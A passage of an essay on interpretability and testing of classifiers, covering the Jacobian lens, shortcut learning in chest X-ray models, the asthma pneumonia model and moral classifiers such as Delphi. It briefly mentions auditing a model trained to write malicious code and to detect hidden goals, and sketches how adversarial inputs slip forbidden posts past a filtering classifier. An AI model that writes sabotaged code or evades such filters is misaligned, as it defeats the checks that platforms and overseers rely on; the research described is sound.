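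The broader disagreement is about whether partial understanding is enough. The DeepMind team suspects that networks contain some legible structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, with the legible structure accounting for the main influences on their behaviour. It is willing to work with the legible part. One commenter objected that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. The team accepts that some researchers should keep pursuing the more ambitious goal. But the messy rules are the worrying part for anyone who has to answer for a model's decisions, because one of them may determine the outcome in an unusual case.

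### Words a model is ready to say

Seven months later, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which presents a method meant to find the internal representations that a model could put into words if asked. The method needs neither an SAE nor a guess about what to look for.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from the same slopes as gradient saliency. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the hidden state h would change the final hidden state, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these slopes over a thousand texts to get a matrix J. The lens then gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

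scores = W · norm(J h)

Here "norm" rescales the vector, and W contains the weights the model normally uses to score the next token. The highest-scoring words are those that h tends to make the model more likely to produce, now or later. An effect that appears in only one of the thousand texts almost vanishes in the average, so the lens picks out a general tendency to produce a word.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" scored highly just before the model named it. When they swapped the directions for soccer and rugby, the model answered "Rugby". To test how much depended on these word directions, they split the model's representations of various concepts into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the intended word into the model's top five answers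 in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Swapping the pure word directions did so in 88%.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) highlights another of these experiments. While the model was processing a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the direction for Spanish with the one for French. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and it gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But it still continued the passage in Spanish. The model evidently used one representation of the language to answer questions and something else to continue the passage, and a probe that detected Spanish could have been reading either.

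The lens therefore shows that information is present, and the swaps show what the model uses it for, but neither shows how the model computed it. The basic version of the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. It is still useful in an audit. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens picked up the words "secretly" and "trick".

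Nanda, who contributed to the external commentary, reproduced the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations an auditor might not have considered. He also expects many false positives and doesn't expect it to flag everything important.

### What an inspection can certify

A developer can now support some narrow claims about a model by inspecting it. For the inputs she tried, she can state how accurately a probe reads a given fact from a given layer, or how much the answer changes when she replaces a component. If she finds signs of a hidden goal, and altering them changes the model's behaviour as she predicted, she has good evidence that the goal is there. For a very small network, such as one that learned modular addition, she may be able to describe the whole algorithm.

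She can't certify that something is absent. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and this remainder may contain concepts as well as noise. The DeepMind team reports that larger SAEs pick up new concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. Gurnee and colleagues also found that 6–7% of a representation's variance could largely determine what the model reported, so a small part of what an SAE misses could matter just as much. Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

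Inspecting a network also doesn't guarantee how it will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. A component that represents a plea of self-defence in ordinary English might respond differently to an unfamiliar dialect, or another component might outweigh it there. To find out, the developer would have to run the model on sentences in that dialect and compare its verdicts with the right ones, so she would need to know the right verdicts already.

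## Image classifiers: when testing can stand in for understanding

For photographs of cats, the developer knows the right answers. Whether an animal is a cat doesn't depend on the classifier's output or on the picture's training label, and almost anyone can check by looking. Researchers use the term "ground truth" for a correct answer that people can establish independently in this way.

Mistakes about cats are also easy to spot and do little harm. If a phone files a fox under "cats", its owner sees the fox when she scrolls through the album and moves it. If a warehouse camera confuses a brake disc with a clutch plate, the part doesn't fit and the mechanic sends it back. Neither needs to know how the network tells the objects apart, because they can count how often it fails and decide whether that error rate is acceptable.

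### What an error rate covers

Suppose an engineer tests a cat classifier on 10,000 photographs that were not in its training data and finds 200 errors. Her estimate of the error rate is p = 0.02. Another 10,000 photographs would give a slightly different count, and the standard error measures how much such estimates typically vary:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) = 0.0014

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side, from 1.7% to 2.3%. The formula doesn't use the network's weights or activations, so it would give the same interval for a decision tree or a human sorter that made 200 mistakes.

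The interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. It applies to new photographs if they resemble the test photographs. If the engineer tested the classifier on studio portraits and people use it on blurry snapshots, testing it on another million studio portraits would narrow the interval without making it apply to the snapshots.

A low average error rate can also hide a group that the classifier usually gets wrong. If 50 of the 10,000 photographs show hairless cats and the network gets 40 of those wrong, its error rate for hairless cats is 80%, but its overall error rate can still be 2%. The engineer would find this out if she thought to test hairless cats separately.

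Shortcuts are harder to catch because they produce right answers on the test. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about. The science magazine Nautilus describes a network that answered questions about pictures by examining one small patch at a time. When asked whether a window had drapes, the network started at the bottom of the picture and stopped if it found a bed. In its dataset, windows with drapes were apparently often in bedrooms, so the network would mostly have answered correctly when tested on more pictures from that dataset.

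### Pneumonia and the hospital's token

The best-known medical case is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels treated as correct answers were mostly radiologists' opinions, which software had extracted from their written reports.

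The measure of performance was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The reason is that 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images had the pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. As a result, about 91% of the two hospitals' pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of their other images came from NIH. Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 without looking at the lungs at all, just by ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. When they tested their network on one hospital's images at a time, so that knowing the hospital couldn't help, its AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733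 for NIH.

To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the problem, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia was equally common overall in all five, but the share of cases from each hospital differed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
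| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Of the five networks, the one with the worst score on the ordinary test had the best score in Indiana. An engineer who chose by the ordinary test would have picked the network that did worst at a new hospital.

A separate network could identify the source hospital of more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and of those from Mount Sinai. One cue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem. The researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

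Using a network only in the hospital that supplied its training data doesn't fully solve the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Zech and colleagues noticed this only after looking through the images by hand.

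The drop at new hospitals was statistically significant in only three of the five comparisons between hospitals. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so its figures are imprecise (the 0.815 has an interval from 0.745 to 0.885). The experiment with the five training sets is stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the result changed with it.

### COVID-19 from the lettering

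In 2020 many groups announced networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system in the usual way. They combined 408 COVID-19 images from an online collection, much of it taken from scientific publications, with pre-pandemic NIH images as negatives. Because the positive and negative images came from different sources, any difference between the sources, even the style of the lettering, predicted the label perfectly.

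The networks did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the first set gave a similar drop, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. Simpler models did no better, and counting an image as positive only when a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it did not help either.

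Saliency maps highlighted the text markers at the edges of the images. Since such maps can mislead, DeGrave and colleagues checked the result by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. The swap multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive one by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds.

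The networks probably did respond to signs of the disease. When the researchers trained another network to make negative images look positive, it altered the markers and borders but also clouded the lungs, as a radiologist would expect.

The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021 (Allen School, University of Washington, 2021), points out that testing a network at another hospital can fail to expose a shortcut, because some shortcuts work there too. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so if either correlates with COVID-19 in both places, relying on it improves the network's score on the external test. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, so a network might learn to detect the tube. It could score well in every hospital's archive and still miss a patient in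 the emergency room who hasn't had a tube put in yet.

Other groups found similar drops. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three published COVID-19 networks. All had AUCs above 0.93 on the public COVIDx dataset but did far worse on outside images. Staying within one institution may not prevent such drops. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report a model with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that modern architectures did well on their own data but significantly worse on other hospitals' data.

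There are exceptions. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC between 0.79 and 0.82 on four clinical datasets with 15,097 patients. These scores are well below 0.93, but a hospital could plan around them. The tests also showed that the model, at its fixed threshold, missed about half the COVID-19 cases. Testing can stand in for understanding here because the results are stable across datasets, even if they show that the model isn't good enough.

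Researchers can also test the data instead of the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked whether networks that respond to particular shortcuts could separate positive from negative images. It found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, but none of this kind in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Such a detector can rule out only the shortcut it was built for.

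### Shortcuts learned before the task

The pneumonia network started from weights trained on labelled everyday photographs. Many newer medical classifiers instead start from a foundation model, a large network that other people have already trained by self-supervised learning on a great many medical images. If the foundation model represents the lettering on an X-ray more strongly than the lungs, every classifier built on it may inherit the problem.

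Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found this in PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match medical images with their captions. They built a COVID-19 classifier on it, using the same kind of mixed data that DeGrave and colleagues had criticised. It was right 88.6% of the time overall, but only 75.2% on images from the online collection that contained the COVID-19 cases. It gave false positives for ten of the 70 healthy patients (14%), and all ten were among the 25 healthy patients in that collection (40%). With so few images the 40% is very uncertain (anything from about 20% to 60% is plausible), but the errors all fell in the more varied collection, which is closer to what a clinic would encounter.

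Tracing the similarity that PubMedCLIP assigned to pairs of COVID-19 images showed that it came largely from lettering on both images. Training a network to match images to captions encourages this shortcut because it rewards the network for picking up text.

The problem also affected pictures of ordinary objects. When the researchers put a logo on every picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier using CLIP, the general model from which PubMedCLIP derives, fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. They then removed the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text, and accuracy with the logos returned to 85.0%. The lower score showed that something was wrong, but to repair the network they needed to know roughly what it responded to.

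The people running the warehouse with the brake discs should worry a little too. Kauffmann and colleagues tested systems that look for manufacturing defects. They kept the products and the definition of a defect the same, and changed only the software that shrinks each photograph to the required size. The new software produced smoother, better pictures, but both systems did worse. PatchCore, which uses a deep network, dropped from 0.92 to 0.85 on the F1 score, a measure that combines missed defects and false alarms. A simpler system that compares pixels directly went from missing 4% of defects to 26%.

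*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that images of stained tissue clustered in the models' representations more strongly by medical centre than by tissue or cancer type. The paper's robustness index compares how far cancer type and medical centre determine an image's 50 nearest neighbours, which are the images the model represents as most similar to it. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above one, the value at which cancer type starts to matter more than medical centre.

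This does not prove that classifiers built on the other models rely on the medical centre. Neuron C in the coloured-objects network also carried information that its task didn't require. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about hospitals and scanners, and reports an experiment by Zhang on the pathology model UNI. After Zhang suppressed the hospital signal, the AUC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for recognising disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of the performance on disease evidently did not depend on the hospital signal. The review also warns against removing such signals routinely. If one hospital receives sicker patients, its scanner's signature is partly a shortcut and partly real information about how ill people are, so removing the shortcut also removes that information.

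### Inputs that somebody chooses

All these images differed from the test images by accident, but somebody can also alter an image on purpose. An adversarial example is an input changed, often invisibly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Anyone who has the weights can nudge every pixel in the harmful direction, using the same slopes as gradient saliency. A small colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If each slope has a size of 0.01 and the attacker changes each value by 0.004, about one step on a 256-step brightness scale, the score moves by

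150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004 ≈ 6

provided that the slopes stay roughly constant over such a small change. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02.

The engineer's 2% does not measure this, because it is an average over photographs that people happen to take. Nautilus describes a related result. The researcher Jason Yosinski adjusted images until a network labelled them with maximum confidence, although a person would see only static. Hardly anyone has a motive to fool a photo album, but some people want to get forbidden posts past a classifier that blocks them. The relevant measure for that classifier is how hard it is to find one input that gets through.

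### A true pattern and a dangerous rule

In the X-ray studies, a better test would have exposed the problem. The pneumonia model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 is more troubling, because the data came from the right hospital and the pattern in them was real.

According to Nautilus, a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the hospital could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. The team had also trained a system that produced readable rules, and one rule was to send patients with asthma home. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the hospital sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did so well that asthma appeared protective in the records. Caruana and colleagues concluded that the neural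 networks must have learned the same pattern.

A test on held-out patients would have missed it. Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of patients with asthma develop complications in intensive care, and 20% would do so at home. A model that gives them a risk of 4% is correct about the held-out patients, because they also went to intensive care. The test measures how well the model predicts outcomes under the old policy, but the hospital wanted to know what would happen under a new one. Testing at a second hospital would not help if that hospital also put asthma patients in intensive care.

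### When is testing enough?

In 2017 the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed that a system doesn't need to be interpretable in two situations: when mistakes have no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem well enough and validated the system in real use. Otherwise, they argued, interpretability helps when the formal problem given to the machine leaves out part of what people want. The photo album meets the first condition. The asthma model fails in the way they describe, since "predict complications" left out "if we send the patient home". Their second condition is harder to apply, because it sets no standard for how much validation is enough. In 2018, someone who saw the pneumonia network achieve an AUC of 0.931 on thousands of held-out images could have thought it well validated.

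Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, argued in 2019 that medicine should put demonstrated accuracy ahead of explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and many treatments with a convincing explanation turned out to be useless. The X-ray cases give his argument considerable support. Testing in Indiana exposed the pneumonia network's weakness without anyone reading its weights, while a pleasing heat map might have hidden it. But X-ray images, unlike aspirin tablets, differ between hospitals, because they carry traces of the scanner, the technician and the department. A drug trial also records what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas a test score measures how well predictions match old records. Running such a trial on the asthma rule would have meant sending people with asthma home to see how many got worse, but the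 doctors could reject the rule without a trial because they could read it.

The asthma case is therefore the best argument for the position of Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In a 2019 paper, she urged people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and to use models that are readable from the start. She disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and diagnoses. She also distrusts explanations added afterwards, and asked in Nautilus whether people just pick the explanation they "want" to be correct.

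Rudin's advice is harder to follow with images. A list of rules about 150,528 brightness values would be no easier to read than a network, though she points to networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with stored examples. If such a network matched the corner of an X-ray with a stored picture of a metal token, a radiologist would see the problem at once, but she might miss it if the match depended on a faint difference in contrast. Readable rules also help only when the reader can tell that a rule is wrong. The Pittsburgh doctors already knew about asthma, but they might have mistaken a false rule about some obscure condition for a discovery.

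Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, thinks that opacity gets too much of the blame. She asks whether a model can help us understand the thing it models, which is a different question from whether we can rely on its outputs, but her answer bears on both. What limits understanding, she argues, is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque:

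- A melanoma classifier sorts pictures of moles. Dermatologists already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the link is strong, at least for the mostly white skin in the training images.
- "Deep patient", trained on the records of about 700,000 people, predicts 78 medical problems. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, possibly because doctors screen for it at routine check-ups. This suggests that it partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests, so the link is weaker.
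- A classifier of faces guessed which of two people on a dating site was gay, with an accuracy of 91% for men and 83% for women when it had five photographs of each. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with such hormones.

All three are equally opaque, so Sullivan concludes that opacity can't explain the difference. The comparison works well against the face classifier, whose high score shows only that the labels can be predicted from the pictures, not why.

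The pneumonia network is a harder case for Sullivan. Medicine has plenty of evidence that pneumonia shows up on X-rays, so the link between the images and the disease was about as strong as for moles. Yet the network relied heavily on which hospital an X-ray came from. Researchers lacked evidence that this network used the part of the image that medicine knows about, and getting that evidence requires finding out what the network responds to. Sullivan accepts that we need some knowledge of this kind, and thinks that indirect tools like saliency maps can supply enough of it. Beisbart is less optimistic, and replies in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that a network can provide an explanation in the full sense only if it contains one, and that scientists typically do not know whether it does.

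For a mole, at least, they don't have to settle this before relying on the classifier, because a pathologist can examine the tissue. The result may show that the network and the dermatologist were both wrong. Testing a classifier of moral judgements in the same way would require something that could show a verdict to be wrong even when the annotators agreed with it.

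## Classifiers of moral judgement: what a test score measures

Suppose a photograph shows someone reading a book at the wheel of a moving car. One classifier labels it "book" and another labels it "wrong". Anyone who doubts the first label can enlarge the picture or look inside the car, because whether the object is a book doesn't depend on what the annotators wrote. It is less clear how to check the second label. Crash statistics can show how much reading at the wheel raises the risk of killing somebody, but a person still has to judge whether it is wrong to impose that risk on others in order to read. Nearly everyone thinks it is. A developer who wants to test the second classifier therefore compares its answers with people's answers.

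*Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduces NormLens, a dataset of such cases. It combines about 2,200 pictures with usually harmless actions, such as reading a book. Five people judged whether each action would be wrong, okay or physically impossible in the situation shown, and explained their answers. Another worker then reviewed each explanation, and the researchers discarded any judgement whose explanation the worker rejected.

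Even after this filtering, the annotators were unanimous about only 934 situations, or 42%. They gave two answers for 1,049 situations and all three for another 230. Much of the disagreement was about whether the action was possible, which is mostly a factual question. But in about a quarter of all situations, at least one annotator chose "wrong" and another "okay". In one case, someone thought it rude to read a book during a concert, while others thought it fine or merely impractical.

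Han and colleagues count a model's answer as right if at least one annotator gave it. GPT-4, working from another model's descriptions of the pictures, scored 74.7% when annotators were unanimous and 85.9% when they gave two answers. It scored higher on the disputed cases because two of the three possible answers counted as right. Random guessing would score 33% on the unanimous cases and 67% on the disputed ones, so GPT-4 covered 62% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score on the unanimous cases and 58% on the disputed ones. Newer models would probably score higher, but the scoring rule would inflate their scores in the same way.

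### Jack, Jill and the violinist

Moral classifiers are older than large language models. Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, used a small neural network to explore a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Dancy is a particularist, which means he thinks moral questions have right answers but that we don't need general principles to find them. When critics asked how anyone could then learn right from wrong, he suggested that neural networks, which learn from cases, might show how. Guarini concluded that a network might classify non-trivial cases without principles, but that reclassifying a case was more of a problem.

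*Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) describes a later network with 24 hidden neurons. It receives each case one phrase at a time, for example "Jill", "kills", "Jack", "in self-defence", and outputs 1 for permissible or −1 for impermissible. In every case, Jack or Jill kills somebody or allows somebody to die, and the cases differ in their motives and consequences. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others.

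Guarini based some of the cases on a thought experiment by Judith Thomson. You wake up in hospital to find that a society of music lovers has connected you to a famous violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson argued that if you may walk away, a woman who is pregnant after a rape may have an abortion. Some people reject the comparison because they think leaving the violinist is letting him die, whereas abortion is killing. Guarini used their view for the labels, so he trained the network to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing someone for the same reason as impermissible.

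He was not taking sides, and the procedure doesn't favour either side. Someone who agrees with Thomson could relabel the killings as permissible and train the same architecture again. If the training went equally well, the two networks would have the same test score but classify abortion in opposite ways.

Guarini also examined the hidden activations. The permissible and impermissible cases lay on opposite sides of zero along the main direction of variation, but one impermissible case was closer to the permissible group. In that case, Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden, sparing herself nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. Closeness here means Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how spread out each group is. If one group is centred on 0 with a spread of 1 and another on 10 with a spread of 4, a point at 4 is four spreads from the first centre but only one and a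 half from the second, so it counts as closer to the second.

The network was trained on many permissible cases with the same benefits to Jill, and these benefits pulled the case towards the permissible group, although the killing outweighed them in the final output. Guarini thinks something similar may happen in a person who condemns abortion after rape but feels the force of Thomson's comparison. He had to work out what the network was doing himself, because it doesn't explain its outputs, and he could do so only because the network was tiny and its inputs were phrases he had chosen.

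### From clear cases to Delphi

In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a benchmark that tests language models on descriptions of everyday situations. Its tasks cover common-sense morality, justice, virtue, duties and utilitarianism. A question about what utilitarianism implies is easier to check than a question about what is right, because the tester can consult the theory. But this only helps a user who has already decided to follow the theory. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, call the benchmark's scenarios "clear cut". Using clear cases makes the labels more trustworthy, but it reveals little about how a model handles the cases people argue over.

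The best-known moral classifier is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington and described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They started with UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5 further trained on common-sense questions. Common-sense knowledge matters because a person must know what electricity does to judge whether it is all right to ask a child to touch a socket with a coin. They then trained UNICORN on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements. Delphi reads a short description and outputs a class (good, bad or a matter of discretion) with a few words of comment, such as "it's rude".

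The Norm Bank combines earlier datasets, including part of ETHICS. Many of its situations come from Reddit, particularly a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Where the annotators' backgrounds are known, most were white Americans. Software also produced some of the examples. For example, it turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and the label changed from agreement to disagreement.

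Delphi often responds sensibly to changes in context. It calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The journal version of the work, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), tested this with 259 situations of varying complexity. Adding context to a simple situation always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's. Delphi matched people on both the direction and the size of the change 74.5% of the time.

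### What the 92.8% counts

In the preprint, Jiang and colleagues wrote that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time" on new examples from the Norm Bank. In the journal version, they describe the same figure as the share of Delphi's predictions that "match the judgement labels annotated by crowdworkers". The second description is more accurate, because the test counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the crowdworkers' label.

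Even "match" may be too strong. The figure appears to come from 1,000 sampled examples, with three crowdworkers per example voting on whether Delphi's comment was plausible. More than one answer can be plausible. For example, it might be plausible both that ignoring a friend's call while you are at work is rude and that it is okay.

GPT-3 scored 60.2% on this test, which Jiang and colleagues took as evidence that it lacked moral sense. Its score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included a few dozen examples from the dataset. So few examples can hardly teach a model morality, but they can show it what sort of answer the annotators expect. Part of Delphi's lead therefore probably reflects familiarity with the format and the annotators' habits.

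If people disagree, there is also a limit to how well any model can do. Suppose 60% of a population think an act is wrong and 40% think it is fine, and the label is the majority vote of five randomly chosen people. The label will be "wrong" if at least three of them say so, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

A model that always predicted the majority view of the population would score 68% on such cases on average, and no model could do better on average from the description alone. A score of 80% would be due to luck or to something the model had learned about these particular annotators.

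The table gives the expected score of this perfect predictor of public opinion for other splits and numbers of annotators.

| How the population splits | One annotator | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 75 to 25 | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 90 to 10 | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If opinion split 60 to 40 on half the cases in a test and 90 to 10 on the other half, the perfect predictor would score 84% with five annotators. A score of 92.8% therefore suggests that most of the cases were uncontroversial, that the test accepted several answers, or both.

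Hiring more annotators makes the labels a better measure of what people think. People can also check the majority's answer against the animal when the label is "cat", but a classifier of moral judgement gets credit for agreeing with the majority whether or not the majority is right. If the annotators are wrong about five cases in a hundred, a model that copies all their mistakes scores 100%, while one that judges every case correctly scores 95%.

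### Finding mistakes without an answer key

Once Delphi was online, the public quickly found mistakes. In an article for the Carnegie Council, philosophers of AI Colin Allen and Brett Karlan describe its verdicts on spending different amounts on Christmas presents for one's children. It rated $15 as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Allen and Karlan remark that poorer families might think Delphi favours the rich.

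These verdicts are consistent, since somebody who draws the line between $15 million and $15 billion would give both. A critic who calls them mistaken has to argue that the line belongs much lower, and a defender might reply that it depends on how rich the parents are. Without an accepted answer, it would help to know how Delphi drew the line. It may have compared the sum with what a family can afford, or it may have reacted to the word "billion", which perhaps appears in many disapproving comments about waste. Asking about "$15,000 million", which is the same amount, would test the second explanation. If the verdict changed, the wording would be responsible, and everyone could accept this as a fault without agreeing on how much parents should spend.

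Other mistakes are obvious without such an argument. The first version of Delphi labelled mashing potatoes violently to feed one's children as immoral. "Violently" usually describes something bad, so it probably worked as a shortcut, like the metal token on the X-rays. People recognised the mistake at once because nobody thinks potatoes can be wronged. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi's makers also found that it did poorly on unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.

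To test Delphi systematically for prejudice, Jiang and colleagues used a standard that didn't come from the annotators, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as a mistake. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people or people from regions in conflict. When the statements used "should have the right" instead, it disagreed with only 0.2%. Some of the original disagreements may therefore have been about the facts, since people in some countries don't have all these rights in practice.

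The researchers also built Delphi-Hybrid, which breaks a description into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases, and adds verdicts from ten moral rules, such as "do not kill". It then looks for the set of verdicts with the fewest contradictions. This helped with descriptions like "mass genocide for greater good", which Delphi alone had classed as neutral. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate on difficult queries from the public, but 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. The researchers considered this worthwhile, so they evidently did not treat agreement with the Norm Bank as the final measure of moral judgement. The hybrid also lets a person see which rule or partial verdict led to the result, although Delphi's own verdicts remain as opaque as before.

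### "Unsafe at any accuracy"

Talat and colleagues think better data and higher scores would not solve the problem. They call systems like Delphi "unsafe at any accuracy", an allusion to Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars.

Training fits p(j | s), the probability of a judgement j given a situation s, to the annotators' answers. Even a perfect fit would only reproduce what those people thought at the time. *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a 2021 response to the Delphi preprint, made this point and added that one can't expect Delphi to learn the "inherent and generalizable sense of ethics" that its oracular name suggests.

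Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive, meaning that it reports people's moral opinions and doesn't prescribe what is right. Talat and colleagues reply that an output such as "it's wrong" amounts to telling the reader not to do something, whatever Delphi's makers intended. A survey would report that 60% of Americans disapprove of something, whereas Delphi gives only the verdict, without stating how many people share it or who they are.

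They then ask why anybody should follow the average opinion. They argue that a moral question has no single true answer to check the average against, unlike the weight of an ox. When visitors to a country fair guessed an ox's weight, the average came very close because the high and low guesses cancelled out. Talat and colleagues point to prejudice against Roma people, which most people share in some parts of Europe. A model trained on judgements from those places could learn the prejudice and present it as common sense.

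Finally, they argue that moral views improve through debate, as views on slavery did, and that people can't debate with a model that has no reasons for its verdicts. The annotators could defend their own judgements, but they don't know about the new verdicts the model derives from those judgements. The developers can say that the verdicts come from the public, so it is unclear who should answer for a verdict that harms somebody.

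In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues accept several of these criticisms. They say that Delphi predicts the judgements of American participants and isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions, and that they don't necessarily endorse the judgements in the Norm Bank. They also agree that public opinion needs correcting, and appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that moral theorists should adjust principles and considered judgements to each other until they fit. But they don't accept that moral disagreement makes the project hopeless, because research in law, anthropology and psychology has found important similarities between people's moral systems.

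This defence is reasonable for Delphi as an experiment but weaker for how people use the model. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to choose the more moral continuation of a story and adapted it to detect hate speech, and others have used it to steer agents in text-based games. In each case, a prediction of what annotators would say becomes the standard for another system's behaviour, much as it does when reward models are used to train chatbots.

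"At any accuracy" goes too far if it covers every normative classifier. A large website has to decide which posts to remove, and human moderators would also make mistakes and follow the majority. Talat and colleagues would prefer machines with simple safety features, comparable to seat belts, and models that assist human decision-makers. That is a good plan for many uses, but a filter that assists a moderator still determines which posts the moderator sees.

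### Are there facts for the score to match?

Some moral questions are as settled as whether an image shows a cat. It is wrong to explode a nuclear bomb to save your child, and a model that labels this acceptable is mistaken. Tests made of such cases are useful for identifying bad models, but people go wrong when they take a good score as evidence about harder cases. If 95% of the cases in a test are settled and 5% are disputed, a model that gets every settled case right and picks one of two answers at random for the others will score 97.5% on average.

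Moral realists hold that moral questions have correct answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks, so a classifier can be right or wrong even when people disagree. Talat and colleagues don't clearly rule this out. They say that no measurement can confirm a moral answer, but an answer could be correct even if no one can confirm it. They also call discrimination against Roma people unethical even where most people support it.

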